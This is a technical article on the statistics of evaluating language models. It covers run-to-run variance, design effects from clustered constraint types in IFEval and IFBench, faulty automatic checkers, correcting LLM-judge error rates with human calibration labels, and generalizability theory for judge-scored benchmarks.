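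Pooling GPT-4.1's 495 runs as if they were independent gives an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for performance on new problems and 4.1 points for performance on these 99 problems. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

These values come from runs at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues note that this is lower than many coding evaluations use. A higher temperature or a test with more problems of medium difficulty would probably raise the run-to-run variance.

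Mustahsan and colleagues found lower values for some agents. On GAIA, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across three difficulty levels and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models. The paper's abstract gives the upper end as 0.712, but its table lists 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. With 64 runs per question, leaving out the subtraction hardly changes these figures. A model judged the answers, so some of the run-to-run variance may come from scoring.

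The paper also recommends reporting the intraclass correlation beside accuracy as a measure of an agent's consistency, but this use is doubtful. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% with 0.629. The paper takes the higher value as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But the reported variances imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results changed more between attempts. GPT-5's intraclass correlation is higher because its results differed much more from question to question, while GPT-4o failed nearly every question. W is a more direct measure of how erratic a model is.

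Repeated runs are much more useful in EVA-Bench, a test of AI agents that handle phone calls. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) had a simulated caller speak with 12 voice systems in 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with five calls per scenario. For a subset of the systems, they found that variance between calls in the same scenario consistently exceeded variance between scenarios. On metrics that a program computes, differences between repeated calls accounted for 53% to 100% of the variance, and differences between scenarios for at most 47%. On metrics that a model judges, differences between repeated calls accounted for 40% to 80%, and inconsistent judging for another 5.5% to 37.5%.

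| Test | Design | Intraclass correlation | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems (Zhou, Wen and colleagues) | 99 problems, 5 runs, 14 models | 0.59 to 0.95 | 2% to 23% |
| GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 165 questions in three levels, 64 runs, 2 models | 0.304 to 0.774 | 12% to 45% |
| FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 50 questions, 64 runs, 8 models | 0.496 to 0.735 | 14% to 30% |
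| EVA-Bench, program-scored metrics (Bogavelli and colleagues) | Repeated calls per scenario, subset of systems | at most 0.473 | at least 31% |

On the program-scored metrics, a second call per scenario is worth running once a scenario costs about twice as much as a call. For the coding problems, the threshold was seven times the cost of a run. EVA-Bench scenarios are expensive to produce because each needs a caller's goal and personality, a database and a correct final state. Part of the variation may come from the simulated caller, which behaves differently from call to call. Bogavelli and colleagues check each conversation automatically and rerun those in which the caller strayed from its instructions.

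Repeated runs of the same scenario also show how reliable a system is, which single runs can't. One EVA-Bench system met the accuracy criteria on 50% of its calls. It met them at least once in five calls on 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting them on all five, averaged over scenarios, was 22%. If its results had never changed between calls, all three figures would have been the same. An evaluator who wants to measure the chance of succeeding every time needs several runs per item, even when they add little precision to the average.

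### Repeated runs when comparing two models

Repetition is usually worth more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing cancels much of the item difficulty but none of the luck in individual runs. Let D be the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. With R runs of each model on n items, the variance of the average difference is

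**(D + (W₁ + W₂)/R) / n**

where W₁ and W₂ are the two models' run-to-run variances.

Wang's rule of thumb puts the variance of the difference at about 0.24 for two models with pass rates near 60% and one run each. If both models have the pilot's run-to-run variance of 0.10, the runs account for 0.20 of this and D is only 0.04. The number of items needed to detect a 3-point difference then falls quickly as runs are added:

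| Runs of each model per item | Variance of the difference | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | about 2,090 |
| 2 | 0.14 | about 1,220 |
| 5 | 0.08 | about 700 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | about 350 |

Running each item five times per model reduces the number of items needed for the comparison by two thirds, but reduces the number needed to estimate one model's pass rate by only about a third. The total number of runs for the comparison still rises from about 4,200 to 7,000 across both models, so new items are the better choice when they are free. When items cost money, the rule for R\* applies with D in place of B and the average of W₁ and W₂ in place of W. At $10 an item and 50 cents a run, the rule gives about seven runs per item with each model for the comparison, compared with four per item for estimating one model's pass rate.

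Wang's measurements suggest that such figures are realistic. Across many pairs of models, the run-to-run part of the paired variance was usually larger than the part due to questions, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. The size of the gap varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What was compared | Measured noise |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 programming problems | Typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy | Smallest significant gap: 8 points with one run on the same problems, 2 to 4 points with averaging |
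| MATH500, 500 mathematics problems | Pairs of finished models | Standard error due to questions less than half of that due to runs |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repair tasks | Two training runs from the same starting model | Standard error due to questions about one sixth of that due to runs |

On HumanEval, telling the models apart would require a gap of 11 points if they were tested on separate problems with one run each. Either testing them on the same problems or averaging repeated runs reduces the required gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

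Averaging repeated runs would help the SWE-bench comparison most because the two models are so alike. Averaging 36 runs per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. In practice, Wang averaged each task over five successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The observed gap then rose from 1.7 standard errors, which is short of significance, to 3.5.

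The subtraction in the pilot calculation matters even more here because D is small compared with the noise. To estimate D, the evaluator takes the variance of the item-by-item differences in average score and subtracts (W₁ + W₂)/R. Wang tested this on MATH500 with five runs per question, using the results from about a thousand runs per question as the true value. Without the subtraction, the estimated question variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

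All of these measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not apply to open-ended judgement tasks. Averaging over repeated runs can also make a trivial difference statistically clear. Wang imagines two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second is better, but if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would get every question right.

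### What a pilot of 20 or 50 items can establish

A small pilot gives a usable estimate of the total variance when the pass rate is near 50%. In the 20-item judgement pilot, the standard error of the pass rate is 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 80%. Across that range, the variance of one result is between 0.16 and 0.25. Estimating the pass rate to within plus or minus 3 points therefore takes between about 680 and 1,070 items, a range narrow enough for a first budget.

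A 20-item pilot works much less well for the formatting family. If 19 of the 20 items pass, the exact binomial confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. At 75%, the family would need 801 items for a margin of plus or minus 3 points, not the 203 calculated for 95%. If the true pass rate is 95%, a pilot with two runs per item also has a 13% to 36% chance of producing no failures, depending on how much failures cluster on the same items. All the estimated variances would then be zero, and the evaluator would have to use a cautious guess instead.

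The intraclass correlation is even harder to estimate for formatting tasks. If the one failing item fails both runs, the pilot gives a value of 1. If two items each fail one run instead, the pass rate is still 95%, but the estimated between-item variance is slightly below zero. A true variance can't be negative, so the evaluator would record it as zero, and the estimated correlation would change from 1 to 0 because of one or two items.

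Even for the judgement family, 20 items leave the intraclass correlation very uncertain. The runs disagreed on four of the 20 items, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate from 6% to 44%. If the total variance is 0.24, the intraclass correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.88. With 50 items and ten disagreements, the range narrows to between 0.30 and 0.79.

That is still wide, but it is narrow enough to choose the number of runs. At $10 an item and 50 cents a run, the best number of runs per item is about seven at an intraclass correlation of 0.30 and about two at 0.79. Using four gives an interval less than 3% wider than the best one in either case. With the 20-item pilot, the same choice could make the interval as much as 20% wider than the best one.

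Results from real models are similar. Zhou, Wen and colleagues repeatedly split their 99 coding problems in half, estimated the intraclass correlation from two or three runs on one half, and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because most of the error came from how the problems were split. Adding items to a pilot is therefore more useful than adding a fourth or fifth run. Pilots of this size also gave more stable estimates for a group of models than for a single model. Across random subsets of 50 problems, the group's median intraclass correlation stayed between roughly 0.69 and 0.80, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

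A pilot also has to be worth the model calls it uses. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates school mathematics problems from templates. The number of templates matters as well as the number of problems, because problems from the same template are similar. With pilots covering 15 to 24 source questions, the planning error was between −12% and +16% in the middle 90% of cases, and smaller pilots were much less reliable. But the pilot took 2,560 model calls, while the 100-problem evaluation it was meant to plan took 1,600. Such a pilot is worthwhile when its estimates will be used for many evaluations, such as those of successive checkpoints during training. For a single evaluation on an established benchmark, earlier models' item-by-item results can provide the estimates with almost no extra work.

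## Formatting tasks and other families of closely related items

Formatting tasks appear to need few items. A program checks the answers, so there is no judge to pay and the scoring is consistent. Pass rates are often high, which keeps the variance low. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of IFEval's prompts. At that rate, the formula gives only 168 independent prompts for a margin of plus or minus 3 points.

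Results can also be steady from run to run. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Across three random seeds, the difference between the two modes varied by at most 0.55 points, or three prompts out of 541. However, the models always chose the most probable next word, so there was little randomness to measure. The two modes' scores could also have varied more than the difference between them, if they rose or fell together.

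Consistency varied by model in a harder test by Dong and colleagues, who ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 92.1% on single answers and passed all ten runs on 85.6% of prompts. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B had an accuracy of 73.0% and passed all ten runs on 53.0% of prompts.

Steady results on the same prompts are also weak evidence about new prompts. In Senthil Kumar's study, the reasoning mode lowered every Qwen3 model's score by 0.55 to 3.52 points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For the model with the largest drop, 20.1% of prompts switched, so the paired formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points. That drop is 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance, and the other four drops are smaller relative to their standard errors.

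### The design effect

These calculations treat the 541 IFEval prompts as independent, but the prompts use only 25 types of constraint. One type requires an answer entirely in capital letters, another a title in double angle brackets, and another a minimum number of words. A model that handles capitals badly will tend to fail many of the prompts that require them. In an extended version of the test, GPT-5 passed 80.4% of the prompts that required capitals and 99.5% of those that required a title.

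Suppose a test has k types with m prompts each, or n = km prompts in total. Let V be the variance of one result and ρ the intraclass correlation, with constraint types as the groups. Differences between types then contribute ρV to the variance, and differences among prompts of the same type contribute (1 − ρ)V. As with items and runs, extra prompts of the same types reduce only the second part, so the variance of the overall average is

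ρV/k + (1 − ρ)V/(km) = (V/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With independent prompts it would be V/n. The extra factor is the *design effect*:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would be equally precise. IFEval has about 21.6 prompts per type. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 3.06, and the 541 prompts are as precise as about 177 independent ones. For the formatting family with a 95% pass rate, the margin of error grows from 1.8 to 3.2 points, so all of IFEval would be slightly less precise than 203 independent items.

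A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but each prompt shares it with about twenty others. The result depends heavily on its value:

| Correlation within a type | Effective size of 541 prompts | Most that 25 types can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 541 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 383 | 1,250 |
| 0.05 | 266 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 177 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 105 | 125 |

The pass rates that Dong and colleagues list for each constraint type give a rough estimate of the real correlation. The variance between types is about 6% of the total variance for GPT-5 and about 10% for Qwen3 32B. Both figures are a little too high, because chance on individual prompts also makes the type averages differ. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore plausible but somewhat conservative for strong models. With a correlation of 0.06, IFEval would be as informative as about 240 independent prompts.

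The calculation simplifies IFEval by giving each prompt one type and each type the same number of prompts. Senthil Kumar counts 834 constraints in the 541 prompts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* that 43.6% of the prompts have two or three constraints. A prompt with two constraints is related to the prompts of both types, though perhaps less closely to each. Unequal group sizes lower the effective sample size further, because the largest types dominate the average.

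The design effect also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator only wants to know about these 25 types, in the same proportions, the between-type term drops out and the variance is (1 − ρ)V/n. The 541 prompts are then equivalent to about 601 independent ones, because the test fixes the mix of types, which would vary by chance in a random sample. The figure of 177 applies to a claim about formatting instructions in general, including types that IFEval leaves out.

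### More types or more prompts of each type

As the number of prompts per type grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, the number of types divided by the correlation within a type. With 25 types and a correlation of 0.1, it can never exceed 250, however many prompts the evaluator writes. At a 95% pass rate, the margin of error is then at least about 2.7 points, and the evaluator can get below that only by adding new types.

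An evaluator who wants at least 203 effective items at this correlation has several options:

| Types | Prompts per type | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 1 | 203 | 1.0 | 203 |
| 44 | 8 | 352 | 1.7 | 207 |
| 30 | 19 | 570 | 2.8 | 204 |
| 25 | 39 | 975 | 4.8 | 203 |

Adding 19 types to the original 25 saves 623 prompts, but someone has to write and test a checking program for each new type. The design with 44 types is cheaper if a new type costs less than about 33 times as much as a prompt.

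The earlier rule for dividing a budget between items and runs gives the best number of prompts per type, with types taking the place of items and prompts taking the place of runs:

**m\* = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a type / cost of a prompt)**

At a correlation of 0.1, eight prompts per type is best when a type costs about seven times as much as a prompt. If it costs 50 times as much, the best number is about 21, close to what IFEval has.

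Templates make it easy to overlook this limit, because a program can fill them in thousands of ways. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts about response length into templates. They combined each with 76 word counts and three conditions ("at least", "at most" and "around") to produce 10,944 prompts. If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the whole set provides about as much information as 460 independent prompts about length. Because all of them test one constraint type, they would provide no more information than ten independent prompts for a claim that covers new types.

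The design works well for the narrower purpose of Dong and colleagues, who wanted to know how much the requested length matters. They found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Filling in only one number per template would not have shown this.

Writing new prompts for existing types reduces the risk that a model has seen the exact questions during training, but it doesn't increase the number of types. For example, *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes 57 prompts made using twenty IFEval prompts as examples, with essentially the same constraints.

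### Ten versions of the same request

A type average can also hide how much the wording of a request matters. Dong and colleagues extended IFEval into IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 original prompts. Three rephrase the request, three add an instruction that doesn't conflict with the original ones, and three slightly change the constraint or the task. For example, a blog post of "at least 400 words" becomes one of "around 450 words". Their measure, reliable@10, counts a prompt and its nine variants as a success only if the model passes all ten.

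| Model | Accuracy on IFEval | reliable@10 on IFEval++ | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest drop of the 46 models tested and Qwen3 0.6B the largest. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) describes the 61.8% drop as a fall in IFEval scores when prompts are reworded, but the average pass rate fell by much less. Most models would score lower on reliable@10 even if the variants were no harder, because one failure in ten is enough to fail the group. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independent of the others, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. It actually did so in 78.4%, because prompts in the same group tend to pass or fail together.

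Changing a prompt's wording adds variability beyond that seen in repeated runs of the same prompt. Llama 3.3 70B passed ten runs of the same prompt 85.6% of the time but ten different versions only 71.0% of the time. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1 and the different versions used no random sampling, which should have made the repeated runs less consistent.

Variants of one prompt are a poor substitute for new prompts when estimating an average pass rate. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, ten variants would provide as much information as 1.8 independent prompts. Variants are essential for testing whether a model follows a request however the user phrases it, but that test takes many more prompts. At GPT-5's reliable@10 of 78.4%, a margin of plus or minus 3 points requires 723 independent groups of ten variants, or 7,230 prompts, compared with 168 for the plain pass rate.

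Context can matter even more than phrasing. Ji and colleagues took requests from real conversations in which the user had given the model a role, such as data scientist, and tested each one with and without the role, keeping the task and formatting constraints the same. Adding the role lowered strict accuracy by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Accuracy fell most on constraints that apply throughout the answer, such as length limits and forbidden words, and on fixed closing phrases. It fell less on titles and section labels.

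Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 89.4% to 60.1% in this study. This drop raises the number of independent items needed for a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points from 405 to about 1,020, nearly the same as for the judgement family in the running example. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would have planned for the wrong pass rate, and testing more of them would not have revealed the mistake.

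### Constraints that models have not practised

The design effect assumes that the types in a test are random draws from the types the evaluator cares about. IFEval's 25 types are well known, and developers have trained models on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that IFEval doesn't include, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

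Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's particular constraints without learning to follow precise instructions in general. Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, since they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Their training experiments support some role for overfitting. They trained a model on 29 further constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number included had less effect on the IFBench score.

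Familiarity mattered even within a type. The IFEval score was lower when the training prompts used different numbers from the test prompts, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20.

A bigger IFEval would therefore have narrowed the interval around a score that didn't carry over to new constraints. IFBench is also more efficient. With about five prompts per type and a correlation of 0.1, its 300 prompts are equivalent to about 212 independent ones, compared with 177 for IFEval's 541. Some papers, such as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), use both tests, which lets readers compare performance on familiar and less familiar constraints.

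### Faulty checkers and impossible items

An exact check can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues found several kinds of error in IFEval and corrected them before running their own tests:

- One prompt asked for the "#" character at least four times, but the checking program could only count letters.
- Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six.
- One prompt told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas word for word and also to use no commas.

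Sampling more items from the same source can't correct such errors. Suppose a model passes 95% of sound formatting items, but 2% of the test items are impossible. Its expected score is 0.98 × 95%, or 93.1%. With 203 items, the interval around that score is wide enough to include 95%. With 1,825 items, it runs from about 92% to 94% and excludes the true rate of 95%.

The same few impossible items make up a larger share of measured failure as models improve. In this example, they account for 2 of the 6.9 points of failure. If the model passed 99% of sound items, they would account for about two thirds of the failure.

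A paired comparison removes part of the problem, because both models fail an impossible item and it adds nothing to the difference between them. Pairing doesn't help when a checker rejects a harmless habit that only one model has, such as putting a required phrase in bold.

Checkers can also pass useless answers. Zhou and Shbita tested a program that answers every prompt with the same output, such as "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. The checks cover only form, so an evaluator who also cares about content has to measure it separately.

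Reading the failures by hand is a quick precaution when the pass rate is high. At 95%, a test with 203 items produces only about ten failures. Dong and colleagues also automated the search for faulty items. They gave GPT-5 mini each prompt and the code of its checking program, and it flagged 2,997 of 3,000 cases in which they had planted an error. It may catch a smaller share of the errors that people make by accident.

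### When a small sample is enough

A small formatting test works well when the claim is narrow. Suppose a company uses one fixed instruction to turn invoices into JSON with one fixed schema (a list of the fields the output must contain), and needs to know how often the output is valid for the invoices it receives. The claim covers only one constraint type and one wording, so neither adds a design effect. If the true rate is 95%, 203 randomly chosen invoices give the planned margin of plus or minus 3 points.

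The invoices must still be independent. If most come from a few suppliers, each with its own layout, the supplier replaces the constraint type in the formula. Ten invoices from each of 20 suppliers, with a correlation of 0.1 within each supplier, give about as much information as 105 independent ones.

The result also applies only to the instruction tested. On IFEval++, GPT-5 passed 88.8% of the prompts that asked for JSON, but it passed all ten versions of only 52.9% of the requests. If the company rewrites its instruction or adds a field to the schema, it needs a new sample.

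## Open-ended judgement tasks and the error added by scoring

The sample sizes so far assume that every score is correct. On open-ended tasks, a judge may pass an answer once and fail it the next time, or consistently pass too many answers. Such errors can double the number of items a judgement family needs, and some remain no matter how many items the evaluator adds.

### Noise, leniency and preference for particular systems

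*Random scoring noise* is the variation in a judge's marks when it scores the same answer more than once. *Leniency* is a consistent tendency to mark too high, and *severity* is a consistent tendency to mark too low. A judge can also have a *preference for particular systems* (a system is a model plus the instructions it runs under). For example, a judge that rewards length will overrate a system that writes long answers.

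| Source of error | More items | More scores from the same judge | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Leniency or severity | Stays | Stays | Shrinks only if some judges are lenient and others severe |
| Preference for particular systems | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if judges prefer different systems |

With one pass/fail score per item, the variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, already includes random scoring noise. When the same judge scores two systems on a points scale, the judge's leniency largely cancels out of the comparison because both systems gain about the same amount. It doesn't cancel when the evaluator reports one system's score.

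An LLM judge can score much more severely than humans do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. All 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so an evaluator who chose a judge by its correlation would not have noticed these differences in severity.

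Two trained raters had scored every essay in a second set, written in English, and their average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range. The 11 judges still available all scored lower on average than these raters, by a mean of about 19% of the range. Averaging the judges' scores would therefore have left most of the error in place, and repeated scoring would not have removed it either. On the ENEM essays, nine of the 12 judges met a conventional standard of self-consistency with one score per essay, and the other three needed two.

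### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its *specificity*). In the judgement family, 60% of the answers are good. The judge correctly passes 0.9 × 60%, or 54%, of all answers and mistakenly passes another 0.2 × 40%, or 8%, so the observed pass rate is 62%.

The observed rate is close to the true one because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. With a true rate of 20%, the same judge would pass 34% of answers, and with a true rate of 95% it would pass 86.5%. In general,

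observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the judgement family this is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42/0.70 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

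The correction removes the bias but increases sampling error. Dividing by 0.70 multiplies the variance by 1/0.70², or 2.04. The variance of one observed result is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236, and the correction raises it to 0.481. A margin of plus or minus 3 points then requires about 2,050 items instead of 1,025, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

An unreliable judge also removes most of the advantage of a high pass rate. If this judge scored the formatting family, the observed rate would be 86.5%, and reaching the same margin would take about 1,020 items, compared with 203 for a scoring program that makes no mistakes.

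An evaluator comparing two models can skip the correction if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers, because equally good models will then have equal observed rates. But these errors shrink any real difference. True rates of 60% and 63% become observed rates of 62% and 64.1%, a gap of 2.1 points instead of 3. Detecting the smaller gap with separate items takes about 8,300 items per model, twice the earlier figure of 4,130.

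### How many answers people need to label

An evaluator rarely knows the judge's error rates and has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have scored. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the observed rate and n the number of items the judge scores. If the calibration set contains m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

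**[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²**

The first term shrinks as the judge scores more items. The other two shrink only as people label more answers. If people label a random sample from the judgement family, about 60% of the answers will be good, and the margins of error are:

| Human labels | Corrected, 2,050 items scored by the judge | Corrected, unlimited items scored by the judge | Human labels alone |
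|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 points | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 200 | 7.4 points | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

With this judge, the corrected estimate is no more precise than the average of the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge scores. Methods that combine the two sources more efficiently can get some benefit from the judge. *The RAT* (2026) similarly found that large numbers of automatic labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones on HotpotQA, a question-answering test where the judge often accepted wrong answers.

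A better judge would reduce the number of human labels needed. If the judge accepted 95% of good answers and rejected 95% of bad ones, 500 human labels and about 2,550 judge-scored items would give a margin of plus or minus 3 points. Reaching the same margin with human labels alone would take 1,025 of them.

Published recommendations for the size of the calibration set are lower and suit looser targets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random and kept separate from the answers used to tune the judge. In the running example, 30 labels would leave a margin of about 18 points after the correction.

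Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten good and ten bad answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the running example the two kinds contribute almost equally, so the saving would be only about 2%. They also describe a case in which about 200 labels bring the total width of the interval below 10 points. The judge in that case has a specificity of 70% and an observed pass rate of 30%, which is exactly the rate expected if every answer were bad. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and cutting the interval off at zero removes about half its length. In the running example, an interval 10 points wide (plus or minus 5) takes about 370 labels.

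Human labellers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. If labellers mislabel 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, a perfect judge in the judgement family would appear to accept only 97% of good answers and reject only 93% of bad ones. An evaluator can correct for this if the labellers' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

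Reusing an old calibration set saves labels but can introduce a new bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tests this shortcut with an established model that has human labels and a new model that has none. The judge may make different mistakes on the new model's answers. If it rejects only 70% of the new model's bad answers, but the evaluator corrects as if it rejected 80%, a true rate of 60% becomes an estimate of about 66%, and scoring more items wouldn't reduce this error.

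The judge also needs to be checked again when its version changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and average scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably.

### Why repeated scores from one judge add little

Running the judge again on the same answer takes little compute, but the judge often repeats its mistake. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. On a task from VerifyBench, each model judged whether another model's answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each judge scored 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total.

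On the 150 answers from the easier part of the test, ten scores of the same answer gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent scores. These figures follow from the design effect, since the correlation between scores of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the least consistent judges, doubling the number of scores from ten to twenty raises the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and it would stay just below two however many scores were added.

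Zhang and Martinez calculated these correlations separately for correct and incorrect answers, so real differences in quality do not inflate them. Treating ten scores as independent would make the standard error of an answer's average score about 2.8 times too small. A majority vote doesn't avoid the problem. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the majority of ten scores was correct for 86.5% of answers, the same share as a single score.

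The earlier figure from *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests that judging open-ended quality may add more random noise than checking an answer against a reference. An evaluator can check how much noise the judge adds by having it score the pilot's answers twice.

### The limit on what one judge can distinguish

*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, deals with several sources of error at once. An evaluator estimates how much variance comes from items, raters and their combinations, then calculates how reliable other designs would be. The earlier formula for items and runs is a simple case.

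*Ask Which, Not How Good*, a September 2026 preprint by Atul Anand, applied the theory to benchmarks scored by judge models. Anand combined 14 models with three sets of instructions to make 42 systems. Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand chose because systems scored very differently on it. The study collected about 350,000 judgments.

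When every system answers the same items and faces the same judges, hard items and severe judges affect all systems alike. Only effects that differ between systems can distort a comparison. Anand's formula for this *relative error variance* is

**error variance = V_si/n_i + V_sj/n_j + V_sij/(n_i × n_j) + V_e/(n_i × n_j × n_r)**

where n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge scores an answer. V_si measures how much the systems' relative strengths change from item to item, and V_sj how much they change from judge to judge. V_sij covers preferences that appear only for particular items, and V_e is random noise.

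The second term has no n_i in it. If a judge likes one system's style, that preference affects its scores on every item, and adding items only estimates the judge's view more precisely. The *reliability* of a comparison is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With one judge and unlimited items, every error term except V_sj disappears, so reliability can't exceed

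**variance between systems / (variance between systems + V_sj)**

On MT-Bench with all nine judges, the variance between systems was 0.044 and the limit was 0.600, which implies a V_sj of about 0.029. With 30 items and one judge, V_sj makes up more than half of the error variance, and the smallest significant gap between two systems is 0.63 points. Using MT-Bench's full 80 items lowers that gap to 0.54, and unlimited items would lower it only to about 0.47. Adding a second judge at 30 items lowers it to about 0.48, nearly as much as unlimited items would.

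Anand calls these gaps minimum detectable differences but sets them at 1.96 standard errors, not the 2.80 needed for 80% power. Using 2.80 raises the 0.63-point gap to 0.90 points.

The limits depend heavily on which judges the study includes. Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a weak model, an old one, and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the result from the six current models as the main one.

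| Item set | Limit with one judge, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Limit with one judge, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three scores per answer, and 0.8 is a conventional threshold for acceptable reliability. A single judge can reach this threshold on three of the four sets when the estimates use the six current judges, but on none when they use all nine. The nine-judge result for Arena-Hard is too close to the threshold to be conclusive and is based on only 17 items.

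Reliability also depends on how different the systems are. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between systems fell from 4.5% of the total variance on MT-Bench to 2.8%. The benchmark is therefore less reliable for comparing two strong models than the table indicates. The six judges come from only two companies. In a separate test with five open models, judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, so six judges from one family would provide less independent evidence.

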